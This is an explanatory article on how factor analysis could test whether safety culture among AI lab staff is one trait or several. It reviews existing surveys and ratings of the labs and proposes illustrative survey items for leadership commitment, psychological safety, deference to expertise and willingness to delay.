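# Factor structure of safety culture surveys given to AI lab staff

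## Safety culture surveys and what factor analysis does

Safety culture is the set of shared values, norms and habits that determine how much weight an organisation gives safety relative to other goals, such as output, cost and speed. The phrase spread after the 1986 Chernobyl reactor accident, when the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, an adviser to the International Atomic Energy Agency, used it in its report on the disaster. Nuclear operators, airlines and hospitals have since surveyed their staff about safety culture, usually by asking them to rate several dozen statements on a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

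Researchers usually interpret the survey answers with factor analysis, which finds which answers vary together across people and how few unobserved variables, or factors, would account for the pattern. Results differ a good deal between studies. *Understanding and Exploring Safety Culture* (Guldenmund, 2010) includes a table of early studies. It lists eight dimensions for Zohar's 1980 survey of 400 workers in twenty Israeli industrial organisations, including management's attitude to safety and the effect of work pace. It lists two for Dedobbeleer and Béland's 1991 survey of 272 people on nine construction sites, management's commitment and workers' involvement.

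It is also unclear whether safety culture at AI labs, the companies that build the most capable AI systems, is one trait or several that can vary separately. The separate traits might include leaders' commitment to safety when it conflicts with other goals, freedom to speak up without punishment, deference to whoever knows most about a problem, and willingness to delay a release. No one appears to have published a factor analysis of a safety culture survey of AI lab staff, so any claim about its structure there is a prediction for now.

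### Culture, climate and the reach of a questionnaire

Researchers distinguish safety culture from safety climate, which is how staff perceive the priority of safety at a given time. Guldenmund reviewed sixteen published definitions, nine of climate and seven of culture, and found that the climate definitions roughly tended to refer to "perceptions" and the culture definitions to "attitudes". He doubts that anyone can perceive a workplace without evaluating it, which would make climate research a branch of attitude research. Most of the field still keeps the distinction, and it matters for surveys.

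The reason comes from a model of organisational culture that Guldenmund takes from the psychologist Edgar Schein. The model has three layers. The outer layer is artefacts, which an observer can see, such as documents, meetings and behaviour. The middle layer is espoused values, which people state when asked. The core is basic assumptions that members share and take for granted. Members mostly cannot report these assumptions because they do not notice them, but the assumptions become visible by contrast with a group that assumes something different. A questionnaire collects espoused values. Guldenmund concludes that a survey yields factors and scores whose meaning the researcher does not yet know, so it provides more raw data for a study of culture rather than a finding about it.

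For example, a lab might ask its staff whether they agree with the statement "We would postpone a release if safety tests were unfinished", and an engineer might tick "agree". Her answer reflects how things look to her that month. People at the lab may also share an assumption that none of them would think to write down, such as that delay never makes anyone safer because a competitor will release anyway. Under pressure, that assumption could determine whether the lab postpones the release.

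In late 2019, after two crashes of the Boeing 737 Max, the US Federal Aviation Administration surveyed the roughly 7,000 staff of its aviation safety office, and the results show the same gap between climate and culture. *Safety Culture and Its Assessment* (National Academies, 2022) takes the results from press reports because the agency did not publish them. About a quarter of the staff answered, and nearly half of those disagreed that the agency made data-driven safety decisions regardless of outside pressure. That alarming figure is a measure of climate. Employees and managers described what lay behind it in their own words, including an "unwritten code" that favoured a more liberal reading of risks. The National Academies rank long-term observation by outsiders as the best way to reach deep culture, but also the slowest and most expensive. Climate surveys are cheap and can be anonymous,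 but they tend to catch surface features and passing perceptions, so the National Academies advise combining them with focus groups, observation and document review.

### Culture is not an instrument

Some scholars would object to measuring safety culture with surveys at all. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, an article on what AI developers could learn from past industrial disasters, warn that a safety culture "is not an instrument to be deployed". Following the sociologist Susan Silbey, they criticise engineers who treat culture like an operating system to install. They argue that culture determines which safety actions people see as available and legitimate, but does not carry those actions out. For example, a culture may permit a junior pilot to overrule a senior one, but the override holds only if the organisation has already decided to accept a short-term loss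 to avoid a catastrophe.

This is a sound objection to one use of a survey, in which managers try to raise the score and assume that risk will fall as a result. The evidence for this approach is thin even for safety climate, which should be easier to change than culture. Steijn (2024), reporting a review by Dyreborg and colleagues, notes that leadership programmes, goal setting and performance feedback may change safety climate, but that there are few well-conducted studies and their methods often leave it unclear how the intervention led to the result.

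The objection is much weaker against a survey meant only to describe what staff perceive. Such a survey can show a gap between what managers announce and what employees see them do. It can show that people trust senior management but distrust their own team leads, or the reverse, and those two findings call for different remedies. Repeated over time, it can reveal a slow drift that nobody inside has noticed. The National Academies include all of these among their reasons for assessing safety culture, and none requires treating culture as a component of a machine. Kroll and colleagues also distinguish between having permission to raise a concern and the concern changing the outcome, so a survey with items only on permission will miss whether concerns have any effect.

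Safety culture surveys face an added difficulty at AI labs, where staff may understand "safety" differently. Safety culture usually rests on agreement about the risks, and *Building a Culture of Safety for AI*, a short post introducing a preprint of the same name, lists the lack of that agreement among the obstacles in AI. Most of the harms are also rare, lie in the future or fall on people outside the company. A nurse who reads "safety" thinks of patients, but one lab employee might think of offensive chatbot replies and another of a model that helps someone build a weapon. The two employees' answers to the same item would then not be comparable.

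### The factor model

The basic model of factor analysis fits on one line. For each item,

answer = loading × factor + unique part.

The factor is a variable that nobody observes directly, such as a person's overall view of how seriously the lab takes safety. An item's loading is how strongly answers to that item depend on the factor. The unique part is everything else that affects the answer, including odd wording, a misread question, a bad week, and any real opinion that only this item measures. Researchers usually standardise both the answers and the factor to a mean of zero and a variance of one. With a single factor, the loading is then the correlation between the item and the factor, and its square is the share of the item's variance that the factor explains. If an item has a loading of .8, the factor explains 64 percent of its variance and the unique part explains the other 36 percent.

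Suppose a lab uses four items, with loadings invented for the illustration:

1. "Leaders here would accept a missed launch date to finish safety testing" (.8).
2. "Senior staff back people who find safety problems" (.7).
3. "I can say that a result worries me without it counting against me" (.6).
4. "People on my team admit their mistakes openly" (.5).

The model predicts a correlation of .56 between items 1 and 2. Because the answers are standardised, the correlation is the average, over all respondents, of the product of the two items' model equations. Three of the product's four terms contain a unique part and average to zero, because the model assumes that unique parts are unrelated to the factor and to one another. The fourth averages to .8 × .7 = .56, because the squared factor averages to one.

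Multiplying each pair of loadings in the same way gives all six correlations in the middle column below. The right-hand column keeps the loadings but assumes two factors, leadership (items 1 and 2) and speaking up (items 3 and 4), with a correlation of .5 between them. The correlation between two items from different factors is the product of their loadings and the factor correlation.

| Items | One factor | Two factors correlating .5 |
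|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | .56 | .56 |
| 1 and 3 | .48 | .24 |
| 1 and 4 | .40 | .20 |
| 2 and 3 | .42 | .21 |
| 2 and 4 | .35 | .175 |
| 3 and 4 | .30 | .30 |

An analyst starts with the correlations and works back to the loadings. In the middle column, the loading of item 1 can be recovered from three correlations: .56 × .48 ÷ .42 is .64, and the square root of .64 is .8. More importantly, the model can fail to fit the data. Four loadings on one factor can reproduce six correlations only if certain products of those correlations are equal. In the middle column, the correlation of items 1 and 2 times that of items 3 and 4 is .168, and the other two pairings (1 with 3 and 2 with 4, or 1 with 4 and 2 with 3) give the same product. In the right-hand column the first product is still .168 but the other two are .042, so no set of four loadings on one factor could produce those correlations. Correlations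 from finite samples vary by chance, so analysts use fit indices to judge how close a model comes instead of requiring an exact match.

The researcher names the factor by reading its items, since the arithmetic doesn't supply a name, and Guldenmund remarks on how much freedom researchers have taken in doing so. He also recalls that Schuman and Presser found a correlation between people's answers about economic policy and their answers about a law that did not exist. They could explain the correlation only by a general confidence in government, or a lack of it. A factor behind a set of safety items could likewise be something other than safety.

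### Four pictures of safety culture

Researchers mostly choose among four models, and each amounts to a different claim about what safety culture is.

The simplest factor model has one factor that influences every item in the survey. In this model, people differ in how favourably they see safety at their lab, and that difference explains all the variation in their answers except the part unique to each item.

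In a model with several correlated factors, each group of items has its own factor, and the factors can be correlated to any degree. For example, a person who sees strong leadership commitment may also tend to feel free to speak up, but need not. If every correlation between factors were 1, the model would be equivalent to the one-factor model. Rios and Wells (2014), in a guide to evidence about the internal structure of tests, treat small to moderate correlations between factors as a sign that the factors are distinct.

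In a second-order model, the group factors correlate because one broader factor influences all of them, and they in turn influence the items. As with items, the expected correlation is the product of the loadings. If leadership commitment loads .8 on the broad factor and psychological safety (the freedom to speak up) loads .7, the two should correlate .56. With four group factors, the model restricts the correlations, since four loadings must account for six of them, just as with the four items. With only three group factors, there are three loadings for three correlations, and the data cannot distinguish the second-order model from one in which the factors are simply correlated.

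The bifactor model is the least intuitive. Every item loads directly on a general factor and on one specific factor for its group, and all the factors are uncorrelated. If each item loads .6 on the general factor and .5 on its specific factor, two items from the same group correlate .36 + .25 = .61, while two from different groups correlate .36. The specific factor for willingness to delay would represent whatever the delay items still share once general opinion of the lab is removed. Rios and Wells see this separation as an advantage because small loadings on a specific factor indicate that the group adds little beyond the general factor and that the theory behind it needs revising. However, the model makes strict assumptions. Rios and Wells advise having at least three specific factors with at least three items each, and they point out that uncorrelated factors often make poor sense as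 theory. For example, it may be hard to believe that a lab's willingness to delay, even with general opinion removed, has no connection with how its leaders behave.

### One score or a profile

The choice of factor structure determines which scores a lab can justify reporting. Rios and Wells treat a well-fitting one-factor model as support for a single composite score. When several factors emerge, each becomes a candidate subscale, a set of items scored together. *Evidence based on Internal Structure*, a presentation slide from NAGB, the US body that oversees the national school assessment, gives the example of mathematics tests with separate algebra and geometry scores. These scores make sense only if the algebra items measure something that the geometry items do not.

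Whether safety culture is one factor or several could matter a lot when interpreting a lab's scores. Suppose that on a five-point scale one lab averages 4 on leadership commitment, psychological safety and deference to expertise but 2 on willingness to delay, and that another averages 3.5 on all four. Both have an overall mean of 3.5. If safety culture were a single factor, the first profile would seldom occur except by chance, and the overall mean would lose little information. If there are several factors, such profiles can be common, and the mean hides the first lab's low score on willingness to delay, which is what a regulator or board would most want to know about it.

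Reporting an average also lets a high score on one dimension offset a low score on another, and a factor model cannot show whether strength in one really makes up for weakness in the other. Kroll and colleagues' account of the 1986 Challenger disaster gives reason to doubt that it does, because employees' speaking up did not make up for an organisation's unwillingness to wait. A few engineers warned repeatedly against launching the space shuttle below the temperatures its rockets were designed for, but pressure at the contractor and at NASA kept the warnings from controlling the decision.

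### Where factor analysis fits among the kinds of evidence

*The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (AERA, APA and NCME, 2014) sets out five sources of evidence for the interpretation of a test score. According to its chapter *Validity*, evidence supports or undermines an interpretation for a particular use, never the test itself. A lab survey could draw on all five sources. For test content, experts could judge whether the items cover what safety culture includes. For response processes, interviews might show what staff had in mind when they read "safety". The third source is internal structure, the relations among the survey's own items, which factor analysis examines. The fourth is relations to other variables, such as the link between scores and incidents, or between scores and another measure of the same thing. The last is the consequences of testing. If a lab tied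 bonuses to the survey score, for example, staff might answer more favourably while nothing else changed.

The chapter does not require all five for every test. It calls for evidence for each claim that an interpretation rests on, and strong evidence for one claim does not reduce the need for evidence on the others. A lab that reads its survey scores as a sign of how likely accidents are makes at least two claims, that the items measure the intended dimensions and that the scores are related to accidents. Factor analysis bears only on the first, because it uses only the survey answers and no incident counts. Even if everyone at a lab rated every item exactly one point too generously, the correlations and loadings would stay the same. A survey could therefore reproduce a four-factor structure at every lab and still have no relation to accidents, while a survey with an untidy structure might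 predict them well.

Testing whether scores predict accidents, an example of what the chapter calls a test-criterion relationship, requires separate data on outcomes. Some such data exist in older industries. The National Academies cite meta-analyses in which safety culture predicts safety behaviour, accidents and injuries, but they add that this research concerns personal safety, such as protective equipment and days off work after an injury. There is much less evidence on process safety, the prevention of major accidents. The harms that worry people about AI labs mostly resemble major accidents, which are rare, so a lab might wait a long time for enough cases to test its scores.

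## What AI lab staff have been asked so far

Outsiders have surveyed, interviewed and rated the AI labs, but none of the published results appears to meet all the conditions for a factor analysis. The researcher needs a table of answers with a row for each respondent and a column for each item, and most rows should be complete. Each dimension needs several items, because one item is not enough to separate the factor from the item's unique variance. The researcher also needs a sampling frame, a list of everyone who could have received an invitation, to judge whom the respondents represent.

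### An anonymous survey at six labs

The closest attempt at a safety culture survey of AI lab staff is an anonymous survey by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that works to protect AI employees who raise concerns. AIWI developed it with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved the structure and questions. Any employee of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic or Meta can take part. The four topics AIWI lists are staff's awareness of concerns that someone could raise, barriers to speaking up, how companies evaluate concerns, and the channels for disclosing them. These topics mostly concern psychological safety. None clearly covers deference to expertise or willingness to delay, so the survey could not show whether those two are separate from the rest.

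The survey has a core stage of about five minutes and an extended stage of about ten. Both are optional, and so is every question, including the one on the respondent's employer. This protects respondents but leaves gaps in the data. If each respondent had a 5 percent chance of skipping any one of 20 questions, only 36 percent would answer all 20. The usual methods for analyzing incomplete responses assume that, given a person's other answers, whether they skip a question does not depend on how they would have answered it. An employee who skips a question about retaliation because she fears retaliation breaks that assumption. If respondents leave out their employer, the analyst would have to pool staff from six labs, and differences between labs could then produce correlations that do not exist within any one lab.

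Anonymity also makes it hard to know who is answering. AIWI says its recruitment routes give a first indication, and that it includes trivial questions only insiders could answer. It also monitors data on how people complete and move through the survey. This seems to conflict with the promise of "no metadata collection" on the same page, which a cautious employee might notice.

AIWI plans to delete records with conflicting answers that suggest bad faith. This makes sense for factual questions, such as details of someone's job. If the rule extended to opinions, it might remove the record of an engineer who trusts senior leaders but would never raise a concern with her own manager. Respondents like her are the main evidence that safety culture has more than one dimension, and deleting their records would push the results towards a single factor.

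AIWI says it does not compare or rank companies, and tells respondents that making their employer look better or worse will neither help nor hurt the company. That removes one motive for flattering or punishing an employer. AIWI has promised a report, but it is unclear whether it has published one.

### Reaching staff from outside

AIWI advises respondents to use a personal device and a private network, and it accepts messages through encrypted apps. The caution seems reasonable. In Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, AIWI's founder Karl Koch says that one AI company, which he declined to name, sent the group a cease-and-desist letter over an earlier campaign. The campaign called for companies to publish details of their whistleblowing systems, and AIWI had also approached the company's employees as part of it. OpenAI employees could also lose lucrative future payouts if they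 were dismissed, and Transformer points out that the company can dismiss most of its staff at will.

An outside researcher has no list of an AI lab's staff, so they cannot calculate a survey's response rate. The US Federal Aviation Administration at least knew what share of its aviation safety staff had answered its survey. An outsider might hear mainly from employees who are worried enough to seek the survey out or who feel secure enough to take it.

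This kind of selection can change the apparent structure of the answers as well as their average. In the earlier example, the first two items, on accepting a missed launch date and on backing people who find safety problems, load .8 and .7 on one factor and correlate .56. If mostly worried staff respond, so that the factor's variance among respondents is half its variance among all staff, the covariance of the two items falls from .56 to .28. Their variances fall by less, to .68 and .755, because the unique parts are unaffected. The correlation becomes .28 ÷ √(.68 × .755), or about .39, which understates how closely the items are related among all staff. Without a sampling frame, the analyst could not correct for this.

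Some people have used interviews instead of surveys. Qureshi, introducing a podcast episode, describes long, off-the-record conversations with frontier lab researchers. Perhaps because the interviewer promised not to quote them, the researchers admitted that mass job displacement was coming and that they had no idea what to advise an ordinary 17-year-old. Earlier, *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) covered a government-commissioned report on the safety concerns of workers at leading AI companies. These conversations cannot provide the variables for a factor analysis, because people talk about different things in different words. They could still help with writing survey items by showing which words staff use for a delayed release or an ignored warning.

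### The 82 percent figure

*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a survey in which 82 percent of AI workers said they had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky. 54 percent said this had happened more than once. Asked why, 42 percent cited fear of an industry blacklist and 40 percent cited fear of losing equity.

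The survey comes from Movchan Agency, a public relations firm. It is unclear how many people answered, how the agency found them, or whether any of them worked at a frontier lab. "AI workers" could include anyone who builds a product on someone else's model. Dupré (2026) reported in *A PR Firm Is Using Fake Publicists With AI-Generated Headshots* that the agency had pitched stories to journalists through invented publicists, some with AI-generated faces. This does not show that the survey is false, but it is a reason not to take the sample on trust.

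The 82 percent also covers more than safety, because the agency asked about "safety, capability, or accuracy" concerns together. A worker who said nothing about an exaggerated accuracy claim in a meeting would be counted. The question also combines staying silent with a reason for it, so someone who answers no may have spoken up, kept quiet for another reason, or never had a concern.

Even with a good sample, these questions would be of little use for a factor analysis. Anyone who has stayed silent more than once has also stayed silent at least once, so if both percentages are shares of all respondents, the two answers must correlate about .51 whatever the respondents think of their employers. A factor analysis would treat that correlation as a sign of a shared cause, but it comes entirely from the definitions. The agency in effect asked one question about silence, and its question about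 reasons makes sense only for people who answered yes.

Larger surveys of the field cover other topics. For example, Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a University College London survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers about what worries them about the technology. A researcher can be very worried about AI while thinking highly of her own lab's safety practices, or the reverse.

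### Ratings from company documents

Some organisations rate the labs' risk culture without asking staff. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the published safety frameworks of twelve AI companies on 65 weighted criteria. These frameworks are policies that set out how a company will identify and limit catastrophic risks. The governance criteria cover risk culture, along with areas such as audit and board oversight. Total scores ranged from 8 to 34 percent, with a median of 18. They published the reasoning and quotations behind all 780 scores, which provides a kind of item-level data, but each row is a company rather than a staff member, and the columns record the company's written commitments. They caution that these commitments may not reflect practice.

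For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies in six domains, using 37 indicators. One indicator is "Reporting Culture & Whistleblowing Track Record". The evidence came from public material and a questionnaire with 34 questions, 16 of them on whistleblowing policies. Five companies returned the questionnaire. Each gave one set of answers, so the questionnaire does not measure how far a company's employees agree with one another. The experts graded whole domains instead of single indicators, weighted the indicators as they saw fit, and kept their individual grades confidential. Their views on reporting culture are therefore mixed into the grade for governance and accountability, which ranged from B for Anthropic to F for four companies.

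Outside ratings can still reveal things that a staff survey might miss. The reviewers found Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable but thought the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. A survey could add whether Meta's engineers know about this conduct, which became public, and how much it alarms them.

The ratings cover far too few companies for a factor analysis, with nine or twelve rows against dozens of columns. Even with hundreds of companies, the analysis would show which practices companies tend to adopt together, not whether employees who see strong leadership commitment also feel free to speak up.

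### A leadership questionnaire with a tested structure

The closest published work on a scale comes from management research. In *Measuring AI Leadership*, Akben and Coyne (2026) developed a 108-item questionnaire on how leaders guide work that involves AI. It has three items for each of 36 narrow dimensions, which they group into 11 families such as "Psychologically Safe Climate" and "Ethical Guardrails & Accountability". The subtitle mentions "AI-native organizations", but respondents did not have to work at an AI company. They were working leaders recruited through Prolific, an online platform for paid research participants. They had to supervise at least one person or team and know the tools their team used.

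Akben and Coyne's procedure is a useful model for a lab survey. They first defined the dimensions and wrote five candidate items for each. Panels of people with doctorates then rated how well each item matched its intended definition and the definitions of similar concepts, and 174 of the 180 items passed all three of their tests. They then ran an exploratory factor analysis (EFA), which uses the data to suggest which items belong together, on 590 sets of answers. In these first models, 177 items loaded most strongly on the intended factor. They kept the best three items for each dimension and recruited 601 new leaders for a confirmatory factor analysis (CFA), which tests a structure specified in advance. The 601 were split across three forms of the questionnaire.

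| Form | Respondents | Factors | Estimated parameters | CFI | RMSEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 items | 201 | 9 | 90 | .98 | .033 |
| 30 items | 198 | 10 | 105 | .95 | .058 |
| 51 items | 202 | 17 | 238 | .89 | .062 |

A model fits well when its CFI is close to 1 and its RMSEA is close to 0. The two shorter forms fit better than the longest. For that form, Akben and Coyne estimated more parameters than they had respondents, and they call the evidence for it mixed.

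They tested only one model for each form, with every dimension as its own factor and all the factors free to correlate. They did not test a one-factor, second-order or bifactor model on the same answers, and they left such comparisons to future research. Some of the factors were hard to tell apart. The highest factor correlation was .85, so those two dimensions share about 72 percent of their variance, and a model that merged them might have fitted almost as well.

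The design also makes it impossible to test whether a general factor runs through the whole questionnaire, because each leader filled in only one form and nobody answered all 108 items. There is weak evidence that broader scores may be enough for some purposes. Akben and Coyne checked how well the scores predicted outcomes such as team performance for leaders left out of the estimation. Scores for the 11 families improved on a baseline of established measures in 18 of 21 comparisons, against 14 of 21 for the 36 narrower scores. The evidence is weak because the same leaders reported the outcomes in the same survey.

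Some of the dimensions are close to what a lab would want to measure. "Costly Ethical Enforcement" concerns enforcing ethical limits even at a cost, which resembles leadership commitment. "Open AI Voice and Dissent" covers questioning AI output, a narrow part of psychological safety. "Absorptive Pacing and Responsiveness" involves slowing the introduction of AI to suit a team's capacity, which is a different reason for delay from unfinished safety tests. No dimension covers deference to expertise. A lab could not simply reuse the items, because Akben and Coyne have not published their wording. The answers also came from leaders, whereas leadership commitment, as a part of safety climate, depends on what their staff perceive.

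### Surveys inside the labs

Unlike outsiders, an AI lab has a staff list, so it could invite everyone to take a survey and report how many replied. It also knows each person's team, and it could ask several questions on each dimension. But staff may be less candid with an employer than with a nonprofit. No lab appears to have published a factor analysis of its own staff's answers, though some may well have run surveys that would allow one.

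A lab could let others check the factor structure without releasing anyone's answers. A basic factor analysis needs only the number of respondents and the correlations between items, and a 20-item survey has 190 correlations. With these and the wording of the items, outside researchers could fit a one-factor model, a model with four correlated factors, or any other plausible model. They could not look for careless answers or differences between teams, so the lab would have to check for those itself or let an auditor see the full data.

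## Writing down the possible structures before the survey

An analyst who has already seen the answers can usually find a structure that looks sensible. A lab can guard against this by writing down, before the survey, what each dimension means, which items belong to it, and what correlations each rival account of safety culture predicts.

Researchers have measured leadership commitment, psychological safety and deference to expertise in factories, offices and hospitals, but a lab would mostly have to write its own items to measure willingness to delay.

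### Leadership commitment

Leadership commitment means that staff see their leaders put safety first when it conflicts with other goals. The idea comes from Dov Zohar's work on safety climate. Zohar and Luria (2005), in *A Multilevel Model of Safety Climate*, argue that workers learn a company's real priorities by watching what happens when safety competes with speed or cost. Workers learn much more from a supervisor who has them skip procedures whenever production falls behind than from a safety rule that conflicts with nothing.

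Zohar and Luria gave 3,952 production workers in 36 manufacturing plants a list of statements about top management, such as "Quickly corrects any safety hazard (even if it's costly)". An exploratory factor analysis produced three factors, for monitoring, learning and informing. But many items loaded on more than one factor and the factor scores correlated above .80, so Zohar and Luria treated the scale as a single factor, management's commitment to safety. Employees' answers may only weakly reflect distinctions that seem obvious to managers.

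The workers also rated their direct supervisors on a separate list. Across work groups, the scores for top management and for supervisors correlated at only .41, so an item about "leaders" needs to specify which leaders.

Lab employees cannot observe an executive's motives, but they can see who gets scarce computing power when a safety team and a product team both want it. They may also know whether the company paid for an expensive fix and whether people who do careful safety work get promoted.

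### Psychological safety

Psychological safety is a shared belief that a team will not punish or embarrass someone for speaking up. *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (Edmondson, 1999) measured it in 51 teams at an office furniture manufacturer. Before writing any items, Edmondson observed eight team meetings and held 17 interviews so that the wording would make sense to the staff. One of her seven items is "If you make a mistake on this team, it is often held against you." Respondents rate how accurate each statement is, and agreeing with this one lowers the score.

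Edmondson also ran a factor analysis on these items together with seven about learning behaviour, such as seeking feedback and discussing problems openly. The items split into two factors exactly as she had planned, but the team averages on the two scales correlated .80. Two dimensions can therefore be separate in a factor analysis even when teams that score high on one usually score high on the other.

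At a lab, an employee's evidence is mostly how colleagues react. She may have seen what happened to the last person who said in a meeting that an evaluation looked wrong, or whether anyone admits to botching a test.

### Deference to expertise

Deference to expertise means that whoever knows most about a problem makes the decision, whatever their rank. It is one of five principles that Karl Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and colleagues drew from studies of high-reliability organisations, such as aircraft carriers and nuclear plants, which do dangerous work with few accidents. The other four are preoccupation with failure, reluctance to simplify, sensitivity to operations and commitment to resilience.

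Vogus and Sutcliffe (2007), in *The Safety Organizing Scale*, turned the five principles into nine items and gave them to 1,685 nurses in 125 hospital units. Of the two items on deference to expertise, one is about using colleagues' unique skills to solve a problem, and the other is about patient crises, in which "we rapidly pool our collective expertise". Neither item is about rank, although rank is central to the definition of deference to expertise. A unit in which the senior doctor listens to everyone and then decides alone could score highly on both.

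In a confirmatory factor analysis, one factor fitted all nine items well (CFI = .96, RMSEA = .055). This is weak evidence that deference to expertise cannot be distinguished from the other principles, because one or two items per principle are too few to measure the five separately. However, *Assessing High Reliability Practices in Wildland Fire Management* (Black and McBride, 2013) cites an earlier study of software firms preparing to go public, which suggested that measuring the principles separately was worthwhile, but that study left out deference to expertise.

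The scale's wording is easy to adapt. The *High Reliability Survey*, a version for staff outside nursing, replaces "an oncoming nurse" with "another employee". A lab would also need items about rank. Its employees could report who made the decision in the last incident, and whether a junior security engineer who understood the problem could overrule a director who did not.

### Willingness to delay

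Willingness to delay means being ready to postpone training or release when safety work is unfinished. None of the surveys above has a separate scale for it. Zohar and Luria's list comes close with the item that top management "Considers safety when setting production speed and schedules". Several other items concern strictness when work falls behind, but a plant can follow every rule and still keep its deadline. These items also ended up in the general commitment factor instead of forming their own.

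The Hospital Survey on Patient Safety Culture, from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, also has no scale for postponing work for safety. *Ready for change?* lists the ten dimensions of the survey's current version, which include staffing and work pace. The older version had a related item, "Patient safety is never sacrificed to get more work done". *Assessment of Patient and Occupational Safety Culture in Hospitals*, a German study, includes that item in a general scale called "Overall perceptions of safety". A Dutch validation, *The psychometric properties of the 'Hospital Survey on Patient Safety Culture'*, dropped the item.

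The clearest statement of the idea is the "Conservative Bias" attribute in *Traits of a Healthy Nuclear Safety Culture* (2012), written by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, a US industry body. Under it, staff must establish that an action is safe before they proceed, and do not need proof that it is unsafe before they stop. This is a good definition for an AI lab to borrow, but the document is a list of traits to compare a plant with and provides no tested survey items.

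### Three things that "delay" can mean

A question about delay could measure the lab's readiness to delay, the respondent's freedom to ask for a delay, or the respondent's own opinion about the risks of AI. Only the lab's readiness belongs under willingness to delay. Freedom to ask is part of psychological safety. An employee might feel free to ask for a delay that she knows the company will refuse. INPO also separates readiness from freedom to ask, placing conservative decisions under "Decision-Making" and freedom from retaliation under "Environment for Raising Concerns".

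Her opinion about AI risk is not a measure of the lab's culture. Griffin and Curcuruto distinguish safety climate, which describes observable features of an organisation, from safety attitudes, which are evaluations and feelings. Even if Guldenmund is right that nobody perceives a workplace without evaluating it, an item can still direct attention to the workplace. Beus et al. (2019) warn that items about how risky a job is bias the results of safety climate surveys, because a risky job can have a good or a bad climate. Items about how risky AI is have the same problem.

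AI lab staff disagree strongly about the risks. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources, describes a debate in and around Anthropic and OpenAI over whether to train new models. Some insiders think researchers can find a way to control the most advanced models, while others say companies should stop training entirely. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company had delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for a recent model to allow for more security.

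Suppose two Anthropic employees both know about that delay and read the item "This lab waits until its models are safe". One agrees because they think the added security was what the model needed. The other disagrees because they think no lab can make such models safe. Both have seen the same conduct, so their answers differ only because of their opinions. Bloomberg's *OpenAI safety employee quits, urges nuclear-level safeguards for AI risks* (2026) quotes a criticism that also mixes conduct and opinion. David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, wrote that the company "sprints from one launch to the next", which describes its conduct. He added that it was failing to achieve the care he believed necessary, which depends on his own standard.

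An item that mixes the lab's readiness to delay with the respondent's worry about AI can badly distort the factor structure. Suppose an item loads .5 on each, and that perceived leadership commitment correlates .6 with readiness but −.4 with worry, because worried staff think less of their leaders. The item's correlation with a leadership item that loads .8 is then .8 × (.5 × .6 − .5 × .4) = .08. An item that loads .7 on readiness alone would correlate .8 × .7 × .6, or about .34. From the mixed item, an analyst could wrongly conclude that readiness to delay has almost nothing to do with leadership. A lab that wants to know its staff's opinions on AI risk can ask a separate question and leave it out of the factor analysis.

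### Twelve illustrative items

The items below are illustrations, and nobody has tested them. Two more for each dimension would make a 20-item survey.

| Dimension | Code | Illustrative item |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership commitment | L1 | Senior leaders fix serious safety problems even when the fix is expensive. |
| | L2 | Senior leaders give safety teams the computing power they need, even when product teams want it. |
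| | L3 | Senior leaders count good safety work when they decide on promotions. |
| Psychological safety | P1 | On my team, I can say that a result worries me without it counting against me. |
| | P2 | People on my team admit their mistakes openly. |
| | P3 | I could ask my team to postpone a launch without losing standing. |
| Deference to expertise | E1 | When my team has a safety problem, whoever knows most about it decides, whatever their rank. |
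| | E2 | My team lead changes plans when a junior specialist finds a serious risk. |
| | E3 | During an incident, my team follows the person who understands the system best. |
| Willingness to delay | D1 | This lab postpones a release when planned safety tests are unfinished. |
| | D2 | This lab holds back a training run until the planned security measures are in place. |
| | D3 | Launch dates here move when a safety team needs more time. |

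The leadership items mention money, computing power and promotions but never time, because an item about leaders accepting a late launch could belong to either leadership or delay. Leaving out time makes the two dimensions easier to separate, so a very high correlation between them would be stronger evidence that respondents do not distinguish them. P3 deliberately tests whether respondents distinguish between being free to ask for a delay and getting one. If it groups with the delay items instead of the other psychological safety items, they probably do not.

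D1 and D2 refer to "planned" tests and measures so that respondents judge the lab against its own plans instead of their personal standard of safety. Many staff, particularly those who work far from releases, will not know the answer, so both items need a "don't know" option, even though it leaves gaps in the data.

A lab should try the wording on a few people before the full survey. Vogus and Sutcliffe had seven experts review their items and tested them on 45 nurses, which led to one small change. A lab might need more changes because its staff may understand "safety" in very different ways.

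### Five rival structures

The simplest structure is one factor behind all 20 answers. Some hospital results look like this. In *The Role of Surveillance in the Association Between the Nurse Work Environment*, for example, seven items loaded between .54 and .66 on a single factor. The items range from whether staff feel free to question people in authority to whether management's actions show that safety is a top priority. If one factor is enough and the loadings are equal, an item about leaders should correlate as highly with an item about admitting mistakes as with another item about leaders.

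If the survey measures four correlated factors, items from the same dimension correlate more highly than items from different dimensions. Two factors that correlate close to 1 would be evidence against this structure. *Psychometric properties of the Nursing Home Survey on Patient Safety Culture*, a study of Norwegian nursing homes with 347 sets of answers, reports a correlation of .94 between the factors for management support and organisational learning. The researchers merged these two factors with a third.

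Leadership commitment may drive the other three dimensions. If it is the only thing connecting them, their correlations follow the same product rule as in a second-order model, so psychological safety and deference to expertise would correlate .49 if each correlated .7 with leadership commitment. Edmondson's results support part of this account. Teams whose leaders coached more supportively had higher psychological safety, but the link just missed statistical significance after controlling for the resources and information available to the team. She calls these findings tentative because the same people reported both coaching and psychological safety in one survey.

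Zohar and Luria instead treat the quality of a leader's relationships with staff as a cause of safety climate, and perceived commitment to safety as its core. Finding the predicted pattern would not show which factors cause which. The correlations would be the same if psychological safety made staff see their leaders more favourably, and leadership commitment in turn affected deference to expertise and willingness to delay. Surveys before and after a change of leadership would be better evidence of causal direction.

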